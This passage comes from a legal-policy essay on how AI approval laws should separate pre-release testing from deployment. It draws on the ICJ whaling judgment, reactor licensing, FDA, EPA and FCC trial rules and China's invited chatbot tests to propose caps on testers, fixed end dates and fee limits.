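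Offering free access does little to keep the developer outside these definitions, because SB 1047 covered public use as well as commercial use and the others don't mention price. The number of users doesn't matter in itself either. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act refer to "a third party", in the singular, so one outside customer is enough for deployment. Access for a million outsiders might not count if it were mainly for evaluation. The 10,000 volunteers therefore differ from the dozen red-teamers only in why the developer gave them access.

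### Early access for selected partners

Partner schemes are harder to classify than mass previews because the outsiders are few and the developer knows them all. The partners Anthropic selected for Mythos Preview, for example, could both report on the model and use it to find flaws in their own systems.

California's exception covers evaluating "the frontier model". A bank that runs the model over its own software is mainly evaluating the software. It may tell the developer that the model was slow or raised false alarms, but it would want the list of flaws in its software even if the developer didn't ask for feedback.

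A developer could fairly answer that real systems make the best test. Laboratory exercises don't show how a model behaves in a network full of 20-year-old code, and a partner's report might lead the developer to change the safeguards. The testing exception would apply if the partner followed an agreed test plan, worked on a copy of its systems, and had to report back to the developer. It would no longer apply once the partner is using the results to repair live systems and would object if the developer cut off access.

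Mythos-style access therefore looks more like a first release to a small audience than a test. Both S.2938 and Executive Order 14409 lead to that conclusion without any need to argue about the purpose of the access.

The FRONTIER Act's exception applies to making the model available "to such third party" for evaluation, which suggests that a court should look at each recipient separately. A developer that gave access to twelve red-teamers and forty customers would therefore have difficulty extending the exception to the customers by arguing that the group as a whole was there to evaluate the model.

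Partner access is useful because defenders get the model before attackers have anything like it. If an approval law treats this access as a release, every week of review shortens that lead. But access limited to partners is still risky, because an intruder who steals one partner's password gets the same ability to find vulnerabilities that persuaded the developer to restrict the model. A separate, quick permission that names the partners and what they may do would suit partner access better than broadening the definition of "evaluation" to cover it.

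### What can be observed and what can't

The main advantage of an access test is that people can check whether it has been met. Access starts on a particular day, and giving it to outsiders leaves accounts, contracts and server logs. The outsiders also know they have it. An official can confirm that on 3 March 10,000 people outside the company were able to log in, and doesn't have to understand the model or guess what the executives intended.

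Each exception for testing makes an access-based definition harder to apply, because login records show who had access but not why. S.2938 comes closest to a pure access test, and it treats giving a red-teamer access the same as giving a customer access. SB 53 makes an exception for red-teamers, so officials have to decide what the access was for.

Neither text deals with work that a model does without any outsider having access to it, so a developer can avoid the access rule by selling the model's output instead. Suppose the developer's own staff run an unapproved model over a client's software and sell the client a list of the flaws. The client never had access to the model, so under SB 53 the developer has not deployed it. The same is true if the model trades on the developer's account or sends emails to strangers from the developer's servers.

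The drafters knew that internal use could cause harm. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which treats use and deployment as separate. Under the July FRONTIER Act, according to Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's "development, deployment, or internal use" in an emergency. These laws and bills cover internal use through separate provisions.

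An approval requirement attached only to deployment would lack such a provision unless the drafters added one. It would stop a developer from selling access to a dangerous model but let the developer run a business on the same model. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act avoided this by covering the developer's own use. Officials would then have had to distinguish the staff's testing from their ordinary work, usually with no outside witness and only the company's records as evidence.

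## Judging whether a test is really research

A dozen red-teamers and 10,000 volunteers can have the same access to an unapproved model, so a law that exempts only testing has to consider why they have it. Under a purpose test, whether an activity is legal depends on its purpose. But a company can state any purpose it likes. Its engineers, sales staff and chief executive may also want different things from the same preview, and nobody can observe their motives directly.

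A court can avoid this problem by comparing what the company did with what its stated purpose required. Suppose a developer says it wants to learn whether nurses understand its model's explanations. Giving 40 nurses access for two weeks and interviewing them would fit that purpose, but giving access to the staff of 400 hospitals and interviewing nobody would not, whatever the executives believed at the time.

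### How strict the wording is

The strictest exemptions cover only activity with a "sole" purpose, as in the European Union's AI Act, or activity "exclusively" related to testing, as in SB 1047. A developer that hopes its testers will become customers may fail the "sole purpose" standard, which concerns aims. The "exclusively related" standard concerns the activity itself, so a test that also processes a company's payroll may fail it even if the developer had no interest in the payroll.

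A "primary" purpose, the wording in SB 53, only has to outweigh the others. "Reasonably related" is looser still, because it requires a sensible connection with research and doesn't compare purposes. American patent law lets drug companies use a patented invention for work "reasonably related" to producing information for regulators. In *Merck v. Integra* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this exemption can cover experiments whose results are never submitted to the FDA.

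Suppose a developer gives 50 accountants an unapproved model. On the ordinary meaning of the words, the results would probably be as follows.

| What happens | "Sole" or "exclusive" | "Primary" | "Reasonably related" |
|---|---|---|---|
| They run it on copies of old tax returns and report errors | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| The same, but the developer also hopes to sell to them later | Doubtful | Exempt | Exempt |
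| They pay to use it on this year's returns, and the developer studies the errors | Not exempt | Probably not exempt | Probably exempt |
| They pay to use it, and nobody studies anything | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |

"Sole" is probably too strict for outside testing, since nearly every company hopes to sell what it tests. "Reasonably related" is too loose for an approval law, because the million-user "research preview" would pass as long as engineers read some of the feedback. "Primary" avoids both problems, but a court would have to weigh research against business purposes with no common unit for measuring them.

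### Japan's research whaling

The International Court of Justice avoided that weighing in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), a case Australia brought against Japan. Both countries then belonged to a 1946 whaling treaty, whose members had adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Article VIII of the treaty lets a government permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in numbers it thinks fit, and exempts such whaling from the treaty's other limits. A scientific committee reviews the permits beforehand, but its views are not binding. Japan therefore made the first decision about whether its own whaling was research, much as a developer would under a testing exemption.

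The moratorium took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season. Japan started a research programme the next season and killed more than 6,700 minke whales under it over 18 years. In 2005 it began a second programme, JARPA II, the one before the Court. Its stated aims were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model competition between whale species, study changes in the structure of whale stocks and improve the management of minke whales. Japan planned to catch about twice as many minke whales as under the first programme, and added two species it had not killed under that programme.

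Australia asked the Court to define scientific research by four criteria, including peer review and a rule that researchers kill whales only if no other method would work. The Court declined to adopt these criteria or write its own definition. It accepted that JARPA II broadly involved scientific research. To decide whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research, the judges examined whether the programme's design and execution were reasonable for achieving its stated aims.

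Under this approach, Japanese officials could have other motives, and Japan could sell the meat, which the treaty allows. But the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed, so Japan could not kill extra whales to pay for the research. A court using this method sets the other purposes aside and considers whether the programme would still make sense at the same size. It doesn't have to decide whether research made up more than half of the purpose.

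### How many whales the research needed

Much of the judgment is about sample sizes. Japan wanted to measure, among other things, the proportion of mature female minkes that were pregnant. The number of whales required depended on how small a change the researchers wanted to detect and how long they would wait. If 90 per cent were pregnant at the start, detecting a 1.5 per cent rate of decline required 663 whales a year within six years, but only 87 a year over 12 years. Detecting a 1 per cent rate of decline within six years required 1,617 a year.

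Nobody disputed the formula, but researchers could produce almost any total by choosing the inputs, and Japan's plan explained few of its choices. Japan used a six-year period for minkes but a 12-year period for the other two species, although it said it wanted to study how all three competed. The International Court of Justice noted that the unexplained choices consistently led to a figure of about 850 minkes, and thought this supported Australia's theory that Japan had picked the total first.

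The planned samples of the other two species, by contrast, were too small. By the plan's own calculations, Japan needed at least 131 whales of each species a year to detect a change in the age at which they matured, but it planned to take 50. Even Japan's expert witness, Lars Walløe, called the fin whale proposal "not very well conceived". He also had the impression that funding had influenced the sample sizes, though he saw nothing wrong with that.

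The actual catches differed greatly from the plan:

| Species | Planned catch each season | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, plus or minus 10 per cent | 853 in the first season, about 450 on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50, after a two-year trial stage | 18 in total over seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after a two-year trial stage | None |

Japan blamed the minke shortfall on a ship fire and sabotage by anti-whaling activists. The Court accepted that sabotage might have reduced some catches, but pointed out that Japan had caught only 505 minkes in one season and 551 in another before the incidents it cited. Japan had dropped humpbacks at the request of the whaling commission's chair, and its main ship couldn't haul larger fin whales aboard.

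Japan then argued that the smaller catches could still produce useful results. This probably hurt its case more than the shortfall did, because it raised the question of why the plan needed 850 minke whales. Japan had also kept the same aims and targets throughout, even though it now had almost no catch data on two of the three species in its model of competition.

The programme had no end date, and the judges thought a timetable with intermediate targets would have been more appropriate. Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005 but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither related to the programme's aims. Counting papers can be unfair to long studies. The Court accepted that the main results would come at the end of each research period, but the six-year period for minke whales had already ended.

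### The ruling and its effects

The International Court of Justice voted 12 to 4 that the permits fell outside the research exception, and ordered Japan to revoke them and issue no more for JARPA II. According to the Court's summary, Judge Owada, one of the four dissenters, disagreed with the majority about the basic character of the treaty and how to interpret it. Although Japan's plan did not justify the catch, the Court found by 13 to 3 that Japan had met the procedural rules for submitting the plan in advance.

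The judges expected Japan to explain the objective basis for its permits, and they counted missing explanations against it. An AI law should put the same burden on the developer, which knows why it chose 10,000 users and has the records. An official who had to prove that the test wasn't research would have little evidence.

Japan said on the day of the ruling that it would comply, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014). As Payne noted in *Australia v. Japan* (2014), the ruling did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific or rule out future whaling within the treaty's terms. Japan skipped one season of Antarctic catches, then returned in late 2015 with a new research programme and a target of 333 minkes a year. In 2019 it left the whaling commission and openly resumed commercial whaling in its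 own waters. The judgment seems to have reduced the number of whales Japan hunted without changing its aims.

The ruling also came late. Australia sued in May 2010, more than four years after JARPA II began, and the court ruled almost four years after that. An AI preview may last a month, so an official would have to apply the purpose test before or during it, and courts would review the decision afterwards.

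### Power stations licensed as research

American judges were much more trusting in *Cities of Statesville v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1969), a nuclear power case heard by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 provided for two kinds of reactor licence. The Atomic Energy Commission could issue a commercial licence under section 103 only after finding that a type of reactor had "practical value". Until then, it licensed reactors under section 104(b), which covered those involved in research and development that would lead to a demonstration of that value.

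Section 104(b) was not a full testing exemption, because a company needed a licence and a safety review whether or not its project was labelled research. But a company with a research licence avoided an antitrust review. The Commission had to ask the Attorney General whether a project would harm competition only if the licence was commercial.

In 1966 Duke Power applied under section 104(b) to build three reactors in South Carolina. The reactors would cost an estimated $341 million, add about 40 per cent to Duke's generating capacity and produce electricity for sale. Eleven North Carolina municipalities that were Duke customers and wanted a share in the project objected that it was plainly a commercial venture.

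The Commission replied that nobody had yet shown that large reactors could compete with conventional power stations. When it examined the question in 1966, operating reactors produced up to about 200 megawatts and were not competitive. Each of Duke's reactors would be several times larger. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the Commission's expertise and upheld the construction permits. The court added that some power companies shared the Commission's doubts and were turning back to coal, oil and gas.

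Judge Leventhal, joined by two colleagues, agreed with the result but thought the majority had deferred too much. Power companies had 44 nuclear units under construction at the end of 1968, and he doubted that Congress wanted "vast business operations" to escape antitrust conditions just because the Commission had not made a formal finding.

The Commission would probably have failed the test from the whaling case. The majority understood that the Commission hoped to get data from Duke's reactors. But the Commission's own lawyers conceded that it could decide whether reactors of that size had practical value without waiting for any of them to run. They said results from two medium-sized plants would be enough, and a decision might be possible in 1970. On that account, the research didn't need Duke's reactors, let alone the 40 years of commercial operation that the applicants wanted.

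The judges did set one limit, requiring the Commission to issue commercial operating licences if it found practical value before the reactors were ready to run. Congress then abolished the finding in *Public Law 91-560* (1970) and required new commercial reactors to be licensed under section 103. Plants that already had permits under section 104(b) stayed under that section, but people who had raised antitrust objections at the construction stage could now demand a review. In a later case, the D.C. Circuit recounted that three Florida reactors received operating licences under section 104(b) between 1972 and 1976. Nobody had asked for an antitrust inquiry into them, and the Commission held none.

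The weakness of the 1954 Act was that research ended only when an agency declared the technology commercially practical. The Commission itself had told Congress that the line was "somewhat arbitrary". An AI law that treated a model as under test until somebody declared it reliable would have the same weakness, because a developer can always find more mistakes to study.

Congress has since tried numerical limits for reactors with mixed purposes. Under a 2019 amendment, now in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, a research reactor may sell energy and services, but those sales may recover no more than 75 per cent of its annual costs. Income from research, education and training doesn't count towards the limit. If the reactor costs $10 million a year to own and run, the limit is $7.5 million. No more than "50 percent" may come from energy, which could mean $5 million (half the costs) or $3.75 million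 (half the permitted sales). Even with that ambiguity, an accountant could check this cap more easily than a judge could identify a reactor's primary purpose.

### Questions for an AI preview

The whaling judges looked at several features of the programme together, and most of them translate into questions about a preview.

| Feature of the whaling programme | Question for the developer | Answer that suggests a release |
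|---|---|---|
| Research plan | Did you write down your questions and methods before giving anyone access? | The plan came after the launch. |
| Killing whales | Could a less risky test have answered the question? | Nobody considered using staff, simulated users or a smaller group. |
| Sample size | Why this number of users? | Everyone who signed up got in. |
| Planned and actual catch | What did you change when the numbers departed from the plan? | Nothing. |
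| Time frame | What date or result ends the test? | Access continues until general release. |
| Published output | Who analysed the results, and who received them? | The logs are unread. |

The Court also considered how far Japan had worked with other researchers. This is a weaker sign of whether an AI test is really research, since a company has ordinary commercial reasons not to share an unreleased model with its rivals.

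The number of users is the easiest part to check with arithmetic. In the free preview, 10,000 users send six million requests over 30 days. Suppose the developer wants to be 95 per cent confident that the model gives dangerous instructions in fewer than one in 10,000 requests. A standard rule of thumb is to divide three by the rate, so the developer needs about 30,000 requests with no dangerous answers. The 10,000 users would send that many in under four hours. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need three million requests, which would take 15 days.

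These figures assume that the requests are independent and typical of ordinary use. Requests from the same person tend to resemble each other, so a developer could justify using more requests than the minimum. The developer also has to check the answers, because it can't learn how often the model is dangerous from three million unchecked requests.

A developer that wanted a large launch could decide on its size first and then choose a rate that justified it, as Australia accused Japan of doing. For example, choosing a rate of one in 100 million would "require" 300 million requests. An official should therefore ask why the chosen rate matters and why a test with far fewer users would not be enough. The official should be suspicious if the developer used a much less demanding rate for the same danger in its other tests.

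The same calculation can set the test's end point. Once the developer has checked three million requests, it has answered its question and needs a new one to justify keeping the preview open. Finding one honestly will be hard if the developer has promised users uninterrupted access until launch.

A confidential report to the regulator should count as reporting, provided that it answers the questions in the plan. Peer-reviewed papers were a fair measure of research in whale biology, but an AI developer may have good reasons not to publish how its model helped someone design a weapon.

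### Exploratory testing

Many AI testers would object that their work doesn't start with a fixed plan. A red-teamer may try an odd request, get a strange answer and spend the rest of the week finding out why. Under a strict protocol, she would have had to move on to the next item. If the company could lose its exemption whenever testers departed from the plan, it would tell them not to follow up surprises. This is a good reason not to require a hypothesis and a calculated sample size for every test.

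In the whaling case, the experts on both sides agreed that research should start from particular questions but disagreed about how specific a hypothesis had to be, and the International Court of Justice did not make one a condition. The court also did not expect Japan to follow its plan regardless of events. It criticised Japan for leaving the aims and targets unchanged when the catches departed from them, and thought that Japan would have shown cooperation by reconsidering the design and submitting it for review.

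A protocol for red-teaming could therefore fit on a page. The developer might write that twelve named people will spend six weeks finding out what harmful things a skilled attacker can get the model to do, using any method they like and keeping notes. If a finding needs another month or another specialist, the developer adds a dated explanation.

The need to explore is a stronger reason for letting a developer choose its methods than for letting it test on a large number of users. Some faults appear only when many different people use a model, and the developer can't always predict which faults these will be. It could expand the test in steps, starting with perhaps 1,000 users and analysing the results before expanding to 10,000, since it has no research reason to add users until it has done that analysis. At each step, it would explain what the larger group might reveal that the smaller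 one could not.

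## Limits on sale, numbers and time

Deciding whether a larger group of testers would reveal anything new takes judgement, and the developer usually knows more about it than the official. Regulators of drugs, chemicals and radio devices faced this problem long before AI. They still consider a test's purpose, but they also limit things an inspector can count or look up, such as how many people get the product, what they pay and when the test ends.

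### Experimental drugs and medical devices

A company testing a new drug on people may not treat the trial as an early launch. The regulations that FDA (2012) applies to experimental drugs bar the company from promoting the drug as safe or effective for the use under study. The company may still publish its findings in journals and newspapers, because the rule targets sales claims.

The company also may not distribute the drug commercially or "test market" it, for example by selling an unapproved painkiller in one city to see how customers respond. The label on every package must warn that federal law limits the drug to investigational use.

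The company also may not "unduly prolong" a trial once the results appear good enough to support an application for approval. The FDA explained in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987) that it did not want people to take an experimental drug unnecessarily when the company already had its data. It had first proposed requiring the company to apply for approval at that point and give up its permission to run trials. Companies objected that they might have good reasons to wait, and the FDA dropped both requirements. It accepted, for example, that a company might want to collect more safety data or study another use.

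The remaining limit is fairly weak because the company itself decides when its data suffice, and the meaning of "unduly" is very open to argument. The wording was the same in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Promotion of investigational drugs*.

Medical device rules also require a company to stop a study promptly if the data show that a high-risk device cannot qualify for approval, as FindLaw's *Prohibition of promotion and other practices* sets out. An AI law needs the same rule. A developer that learns its model will help people make a pathogen shouldn't keep thousands of testers on it while engineers look for a fix. When a device study ends, the doctors running it must return any leftover devices or dispose of them as the company directs, according to FDA's *Investigators Responsibilities Significant Risk Device Investigations* (1995).

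The rules on money are the most detailed. A company that wants trial participants to pay for its own drug needs written permission from the FDA. It has to provide evidence that the drug could be significantly better than existing products, and show that the trial's data are essential and that the drug is too expensive for it to run the trial without charging. Even then it may recover only direct costs, such as the ingredients and shipping for those doses, and an independent accountant has to approve the figures. The FDA reasoned in *Charging for Investigational Drugs Under an Investigational New Drug Application* (2009) that supplying the drug is a normal development cost, which the company should ordinarily bear.

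For devices, the price may also cover research and development, and the FDA used the same formula for drugs before 2009. The choice of formula would greatly affect what AI developers could charge. If a model cost $300 million to train and had 5,000 testers, a developer allowed to recover its development costs could charge each tester $60,000. A developer allowed to recover only the direct cost of running the model could charge much less.

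The FDA also lets some patients take experimental drugs as treatment, outside the trials, under an arrangement called expanded access. Permission to charge for this lasts up to a year before the company must renew it, and covers no more patients than the agency has authorised. For the largest programmes, the company must show that its trials have enough participants and that it is making progress towards approval. The FDA worried that large programmes could otherwise affect enrolment in the trials.

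Expanded access seems a better model than the trial rules for partner schemes like Mythos Preview. Under expanded access, people openly seek the product for their own benefit, and the rules limit how many can have it and for how long. An AI law could likewise allow partner access only while the developer continues the evaluation required for approval.

The FDA sets no single maximum size for all trials. Its regulations say that the first phase of human testing generally involves 20 to 80 people. In the 1980s companies asked the agency to delete such figures, fearing that officials would treat them as limits. The FDA kept them as a "general yardstick" and promised not to penalise companies whose trials differed in size. It needs no fixed cap because it reviews companies' plans for human trials in advance. A testing exemption that requires no permission has no such review, so the law or a regulation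 has to set the limit.

### Laboratory products "for research use only"

Diagnostic products show what can happen when a regulator relies on a label. The FDA lets manufacturers sell unapproved products that are still in the research phase to laboratories if the label reads "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." Some laboratories used these products to diagnose patients anyway, and some manufacturers promoted them for that use. Manufacturers thus stayed outside the approval rules even though their products were being used like approved ones.

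In June 2011 the FDA told manufacturers in draft guidance to stop selling such products to laboratories that they knew, or had reason to know, were using them on patients. Manufacturers and laboratories objected, partly because many laboratories build their own tests from these products. The FDA dropped this demand from its final guidance in November 2013 and said it would instead look at the circumstances of the sale, such as whether the manufacturer advertised the product for clinical use or helped laboratories validate it for diagnosis.

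That approach can catch a manufacturer that ignores its own label, but it brings back the argument about purpose. The abandoned 2011 rule would probably suit AI better than it suited laboratories. A company that sells a box of chemicals may not see what the customer does with it, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can usually tell from the logs if supposed testers are using it for ordinary work, such as preparing tax returns. Privacy promises may limit how closely the developer examines individual conversations, but it hardly needs to read them all to see that most use is ordinary work.

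### Test marketing a chemical

American chemicals law permits the kind of small-scale selling that drug law forbids. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that wants to make a new chemical has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and go through a 90-day review. It can apply for an exemption to test-market the chemical first. EPA decides on that application within 45 days, and the company can't start production for the market test until EPA agrees.

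Test marketing is defined almost entirely by limits. According to eCFR's *Definitions*, a company may distribute no more than "a predetermined amount" of a chemical to "a defined number of potential customers" during "a predetermined testing period", and its aim must be to explore the market before wider distribution. J. J. Keller's *Exemptions for test marketing* (2022) reproduces the rule that the application must state the maximum number of people who will receive the chemical and, separately, the maximum number who may be exposed to it. That distinction would be useful for AI, since 50 companies testing a model may use it to send messages to many thousands of their customers.

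The company also has to show that the test won't present an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. EPA refuses some applications, and its *Approvals and Denials of Test Marketing Exemptions for Certain New Chemicals* (2021) lists both outcomes.

Williams Mullen, a law firm, described a typical approval in *TSCA Test Marketing Exemption for New Chemicals* (2025). The company could make up to 50 tons of the chemical a year as a raw material for esters, a class of compounds. The approval lasted 365 days from the first day of manufacture. Every shipment had to carry a document stating that the buyer could use the chemical only as the exemption allowed. The company had to keep production and shipping records for at least five years.

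Fifty tons is a lot of chemical, but the limit means that the company has to declare the size of the test beforehand and that an inspector can check it against the shipping papers. In an earlier approval, from 2002, EPA also barred the applicant from exceeding the period, volume, number of customers or type of use stated in its application.

Laboratory research has a looser limit. A company may make small quantities "solely for research and development" if they are no greater than reasonably necessary, and the rule sets no figure. The fixed numbers apply when the company is openly selling. If one batch is used for both research and sales, the company must record how much of it is for each.

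Even with limits on numbers, a regulator sometimes has to judge an applicant's purpose. Some companies apply for the test marketing exemption and submit the full notification for the same chemical on the same day. In *Test Marketing Exemption (TME) for New Chemical Review under TSCA*, EPA expresses concern that these companies may really want the full review done in 45 days instead of 90. The agency examines such applications closely and refuses them if it finds no genuine market test. An AI regulator that reviewed tests faster than releases would attract the same kind of application.

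### Radio trials and the return of the equipment

US rules generally prohibit selling a radio device, or advertising it for sale, until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has authorised it (eCFR, *Marketing of radio frequency devices prior to equipment authorization*). An unauthorised device might interfere with other people's signals. But manufacturers want to see how ordinary people use a new phone before they mass-produce it, so the FCC licenses market trials.

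The FCC's *Radio Experimentation and Market Trials Streamlining Rules* (2013) revised its licensing system for radio experiments. Universities, laboratories and manufacturers can get a "program licence", which covers many experiments over five years. They announce each experiment at least ten days ahead but don't have to ask permission for it, much as under the class permit described earlier. The FCC excluded market trials from the program licence to prevent anyone from creating "a de facto service" through experiments. A company must still apply for a licence for each market trial.

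The regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the licence holders to own all the equipment in the trial. They may lease devices to participants but not sell them, and may distribute only as many as the trial needs. When the trial ends, they must collect every device or make it inoperable, and they must warn participants of this in advance. If the FCC decides that a trial has exceeded its limits, the trial must stop immediately.

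The FCC reasoned that if consumers owned uncertified devices, it would have more trouble enforcing its rules once the trial was over. It has since relaxed the limits on selling in some cases, but kept limits on what happens after a sale. *Marketing of devices under Spectrum Horizons experimental radio licenses* describes a newer kind of experimental licence that lets companies market unauthorised devices but requires them to retrieve or disable the devices when the trial ends. Under separate rules on advance sales, devices that need certification must carry a temporary label stating that nobody may deliver them to users or operate them yet. The seller must also have a way to track and retrieve them if certification fails, according to a law firm's alert, *New FCC Equipment Marketing Rules Allow Pre Sale of Radio Frequency Devices*.

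The FCC has also had to keep changing its numbers. It once let companies import unauthorised devices for testing in "limited quantities", found the phrase too vague, and replaced it with a limit of 200. In 1998 it raised the limit to 2,000 for devices whose users need a radio licence and left it at 200 for everything else. By 2013 manufacturers were asking for so many waivers that the agency raised the limit to 4,000 for all devices. An industry association wanted 8,000, which the FCC called excessive, though it would consider larger requests case by case. A precise number was easier to apply than the vague phrase, but it went out of date and needed an exceptions procedure.

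### China's invited tests of 2023

Several Chinese companies tested chatbots by invitation before they could offer them to everyone. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023 and put would-be users on a waiting list. Within weeks it reported that more than 100,000 companies had applied to try the model. In April, Alibaba began inviting companies to test its model, Tongyi Qianwen. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public on August 31, once it had official clearance, and several competitors opened theirs at about the same time. Baidu said Ernie Bot answered more than 33 million questions in the first 24 hours and had passed 100 million users by the end of the year.

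China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. If a public service could influence opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The procedure is formally a filing, but in practice a company waits for officials to accept it before launching.

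Baidu's invited tests started before these measures existed, so the company wasn't relying on their exclusion. Older Chinese rules on algorithms and synthetic media did already apply, however. The measures still leave room for similar tests because they don't specify how many invited users count as the public. Registration has become routine. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China had listed 346 registered services, and developers that built an app on a registered model could use a lighter local procedure.

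Baidu tested Ernie Bot by invitation for five and a half months. This may well have helped its engineers, and limiting access probably reduced the harm from early mistakes. But Baidu could choose how many people to invite, and the waiting list advertised the product. An American law that exempted "closed" or "non-public" testing without limiting the number of testers would permit the same arrangement.

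### User caps, end dates and fees for AI

Suppose a law let a developer test an unapproved model on up to 5,000 outside people for up to 30 days. If each person sent 20 requests a day, they would send three million in total, enough by the earlier calculation to test for a danger as rare as one in a million requests. This cap would therefore allow quite demanding safety research while ruling out a "research preview" with a million users. The 5,000 limit is somewhat arbitrary, and the FCC's experience suggests that the regulator should be able to revise it and to allow a larger test when a developer can explain why it needs one.

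The cap has to limit the number of people, not accounts, because one business customer could connect the model to an app with a million users and appear in the developer's records as a single tester. The chemicals rule avoids this problem by requiring both the number of people supplied and the number exposed. A single user can also run hundreds of automated copies of a model at once, so the law may need to limit requests or inference compute as well.

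The end date of a test should be fixed before anyone gets access. A rule against "unduly" prolonging the test would be a useful addition, since a developer sometimes learns what it needs before that date, but it can't replace a fixed date. Some regimes for testing on the public, such as the EU's, also set time limits.

Switching off a hosted model is much easier than collecting thousands of phones, as Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 showed. The harder problem is that people quickly come to depend on a model, and a developer that promised them continuity will ask for more time. The FCC's requirement to warn participants beforehand would help. The developer could state on the sign-up page that access to an unapproved model will end on a particular day, and that nobody should build a business on it. Even after the switch-off, code that the model wrote would stay in use, and a tester may have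 trained another model on its answers.

When a chemical's test period ends, chemicals law requires the company to stop making it, but customers named in the company's application can keep using what it has already made during the full review. A similar rule letting existing testers keep using an AI model while officials consider the application for approval would need a new end date. A model doesn't run out as a stock of chemical does, so without that date the developer would have little reason to hurry the review along.

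A ban on fees would cost a large developer very little. If computing for each tester cost $20 a month, 5,000 testers would cost $100,000 a month, which is trivial compared with the cost of training. The FDA's exception for products too expensive to test for free would therefore rarely be needed. The ban would have to cover indirect payment, because a developer could offer a "free" preview to people who already pay $200 a month for its other models. The ban shouldn't stop developers from paying testers, since many red-teamers earn their living this way. Rules on driverless cars similarly restrict fares at some stages of testing.

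Advertising is harder to define. A drug company may report its results and recruit volunteers, and FDA's *Preparing Notices of Availability of Investigational Medical Devices* (1999) gives guidance on how device makers can do the same without promoting the product. An AI developer usually announces a model's test scores in a blog post, which researchers read as data but customers read as an advertisement. Banning such posts would deprive the public of information about a powerful unreleased model. A narrower ban, on urging people to use the model for their work and on taking advance orders, would be easier to apply and would keep more of that information public.

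### Why published weights can't be a test

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the file and run it on their own computers. They don't need an account, so the developer can't end the test by closing accounts. They can also pass copies to other people and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A licence might forbid any use after June 1, but the developer can't retrieve the copies or disable them.

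Restricting who may download a model's weights helps only until one recipient shares them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied and agreed to non-commercial terms. About a week later somebody posted a copy on a public forum, and people who had never applied could download it. Any rule that requires the developer to retrieve or switch off what it gave out would have to count publishing weights as release, even if the developer calls the model experimental and wants researchers to study it.

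Supporters of open models object that this would exclude some of the best research. Outside researchers need the weights to examine how a model works internally, as they can with the Pythia models, and to repeat an experiment after the company has withdrawn the hosted version. Supporters also argue that regulators should consider how much danger publishing a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and search engines. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead.

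I think the argument about added danger is a good reason to approve publication quickly when equally capable weights are already available. Publication still isn't a test, because nobody can undo it if the results are bad. The agency was also judging the models of 2024, before developers had anything like Mythos. The objection about research is stronger. A law could partly meet it by letting outside researchers examine the model's internals on secured machines, without being able to take the weights away. They would lose some independence because somebody else would control the machines. Small research models like Pythia would fall well below the law's computation threshold, so their developers could keep publishing them freely.

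### Serial tests, split groups and free samples

A limit on each test gives the developer a reason to run more tests. Under the cap of 5,000 people and 30 days, the developer could finish one test, change the model slightly and start another the next day with new users. It could also run twenty tests at once and call each group a separate study. The obvious remedy is one annual limit on all tests of the same model and its later versions. The table shows how four plans would fare under each kind of limit.

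| Developer's plan | People with access | Days of outside use in a year | Allowed if the cap applies to each test? | Allowed if one annual cap covers all versions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 5,000 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Twelve tests in a row, with new users each time | 60,000 | 360 | Yes | No |
| Twelve tests in a row, with the same users | 5,000 | 360 | Yes | No |
| Twenty groups at once | 100,000 | 30 | Yes | No |

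Under the annual limit, a developer that finds a serious fault on day 28 would have only two days left to test the repair. It could plan for this by using only part of its allowance at first, or ask the regulator for an extension limited to the repaired version. Small red teams should have a separate allowance, perhaps 100 named people with no end date, because otherwise a developer would have to choose between expert testing and a trial with ordinary users.

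The limit's weak point is the definition of "the same model". A company could train a slightly different model from scratch and claim a fresh allowance, though at frontier scale that would take months and cost a great deal of money. Retraining an existing model and renaming it would be much cheaper, so the limit should apply to the weights and to anything the developer makes by modifying them. It should also cover affiliates, or each subsidiary could run its own test.

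A company can gain from a test even if it charges nothing, because users learn its product, connect it to their work and stop looking at competitors. The fee rules for drugs wouldn't prevent this, since an AI developer with enough money would give the model away for a year. The cap on users and the end date limit this gain more, because 5,000 people using a model for a month are a tiny share of the market.

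Even within these limits, the developer could give its 5,000 places to the people who choose software for 5,000 large companies. These testers would pay nothing and lose access on time, but many might order the model on the day it is approved. An official could discover this by asking for the list of testers and how the developer chose them. If the stated aim was to learn how ordinary people use the model, the developer could avoid suspicion by picking testers at random from volunteers.

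## Testing on the public

Every tester in a preview can agree to the risks, but the people around them usually haven't. If a tester lets an unapproved model answer a shop's customers, the customers become part of the test without agreeing to it, and so do other road users when a driverless car is on trial. Developers still need some tests like these, because a laboratory can't reproduce every street or office. The European Union and California both treat such tests as a separate stage between the laboratory and the market, and both require permission for them.

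### The European procedure

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its duties to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. A company has to meet those duties before it sells such a system or puts it into service. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point, except testing in real-world conditions. A company can therefore test its ranking software on old applications in its own office without any duties under the Act, but the exemption doesn't cover a test on current applicants at a real employer.

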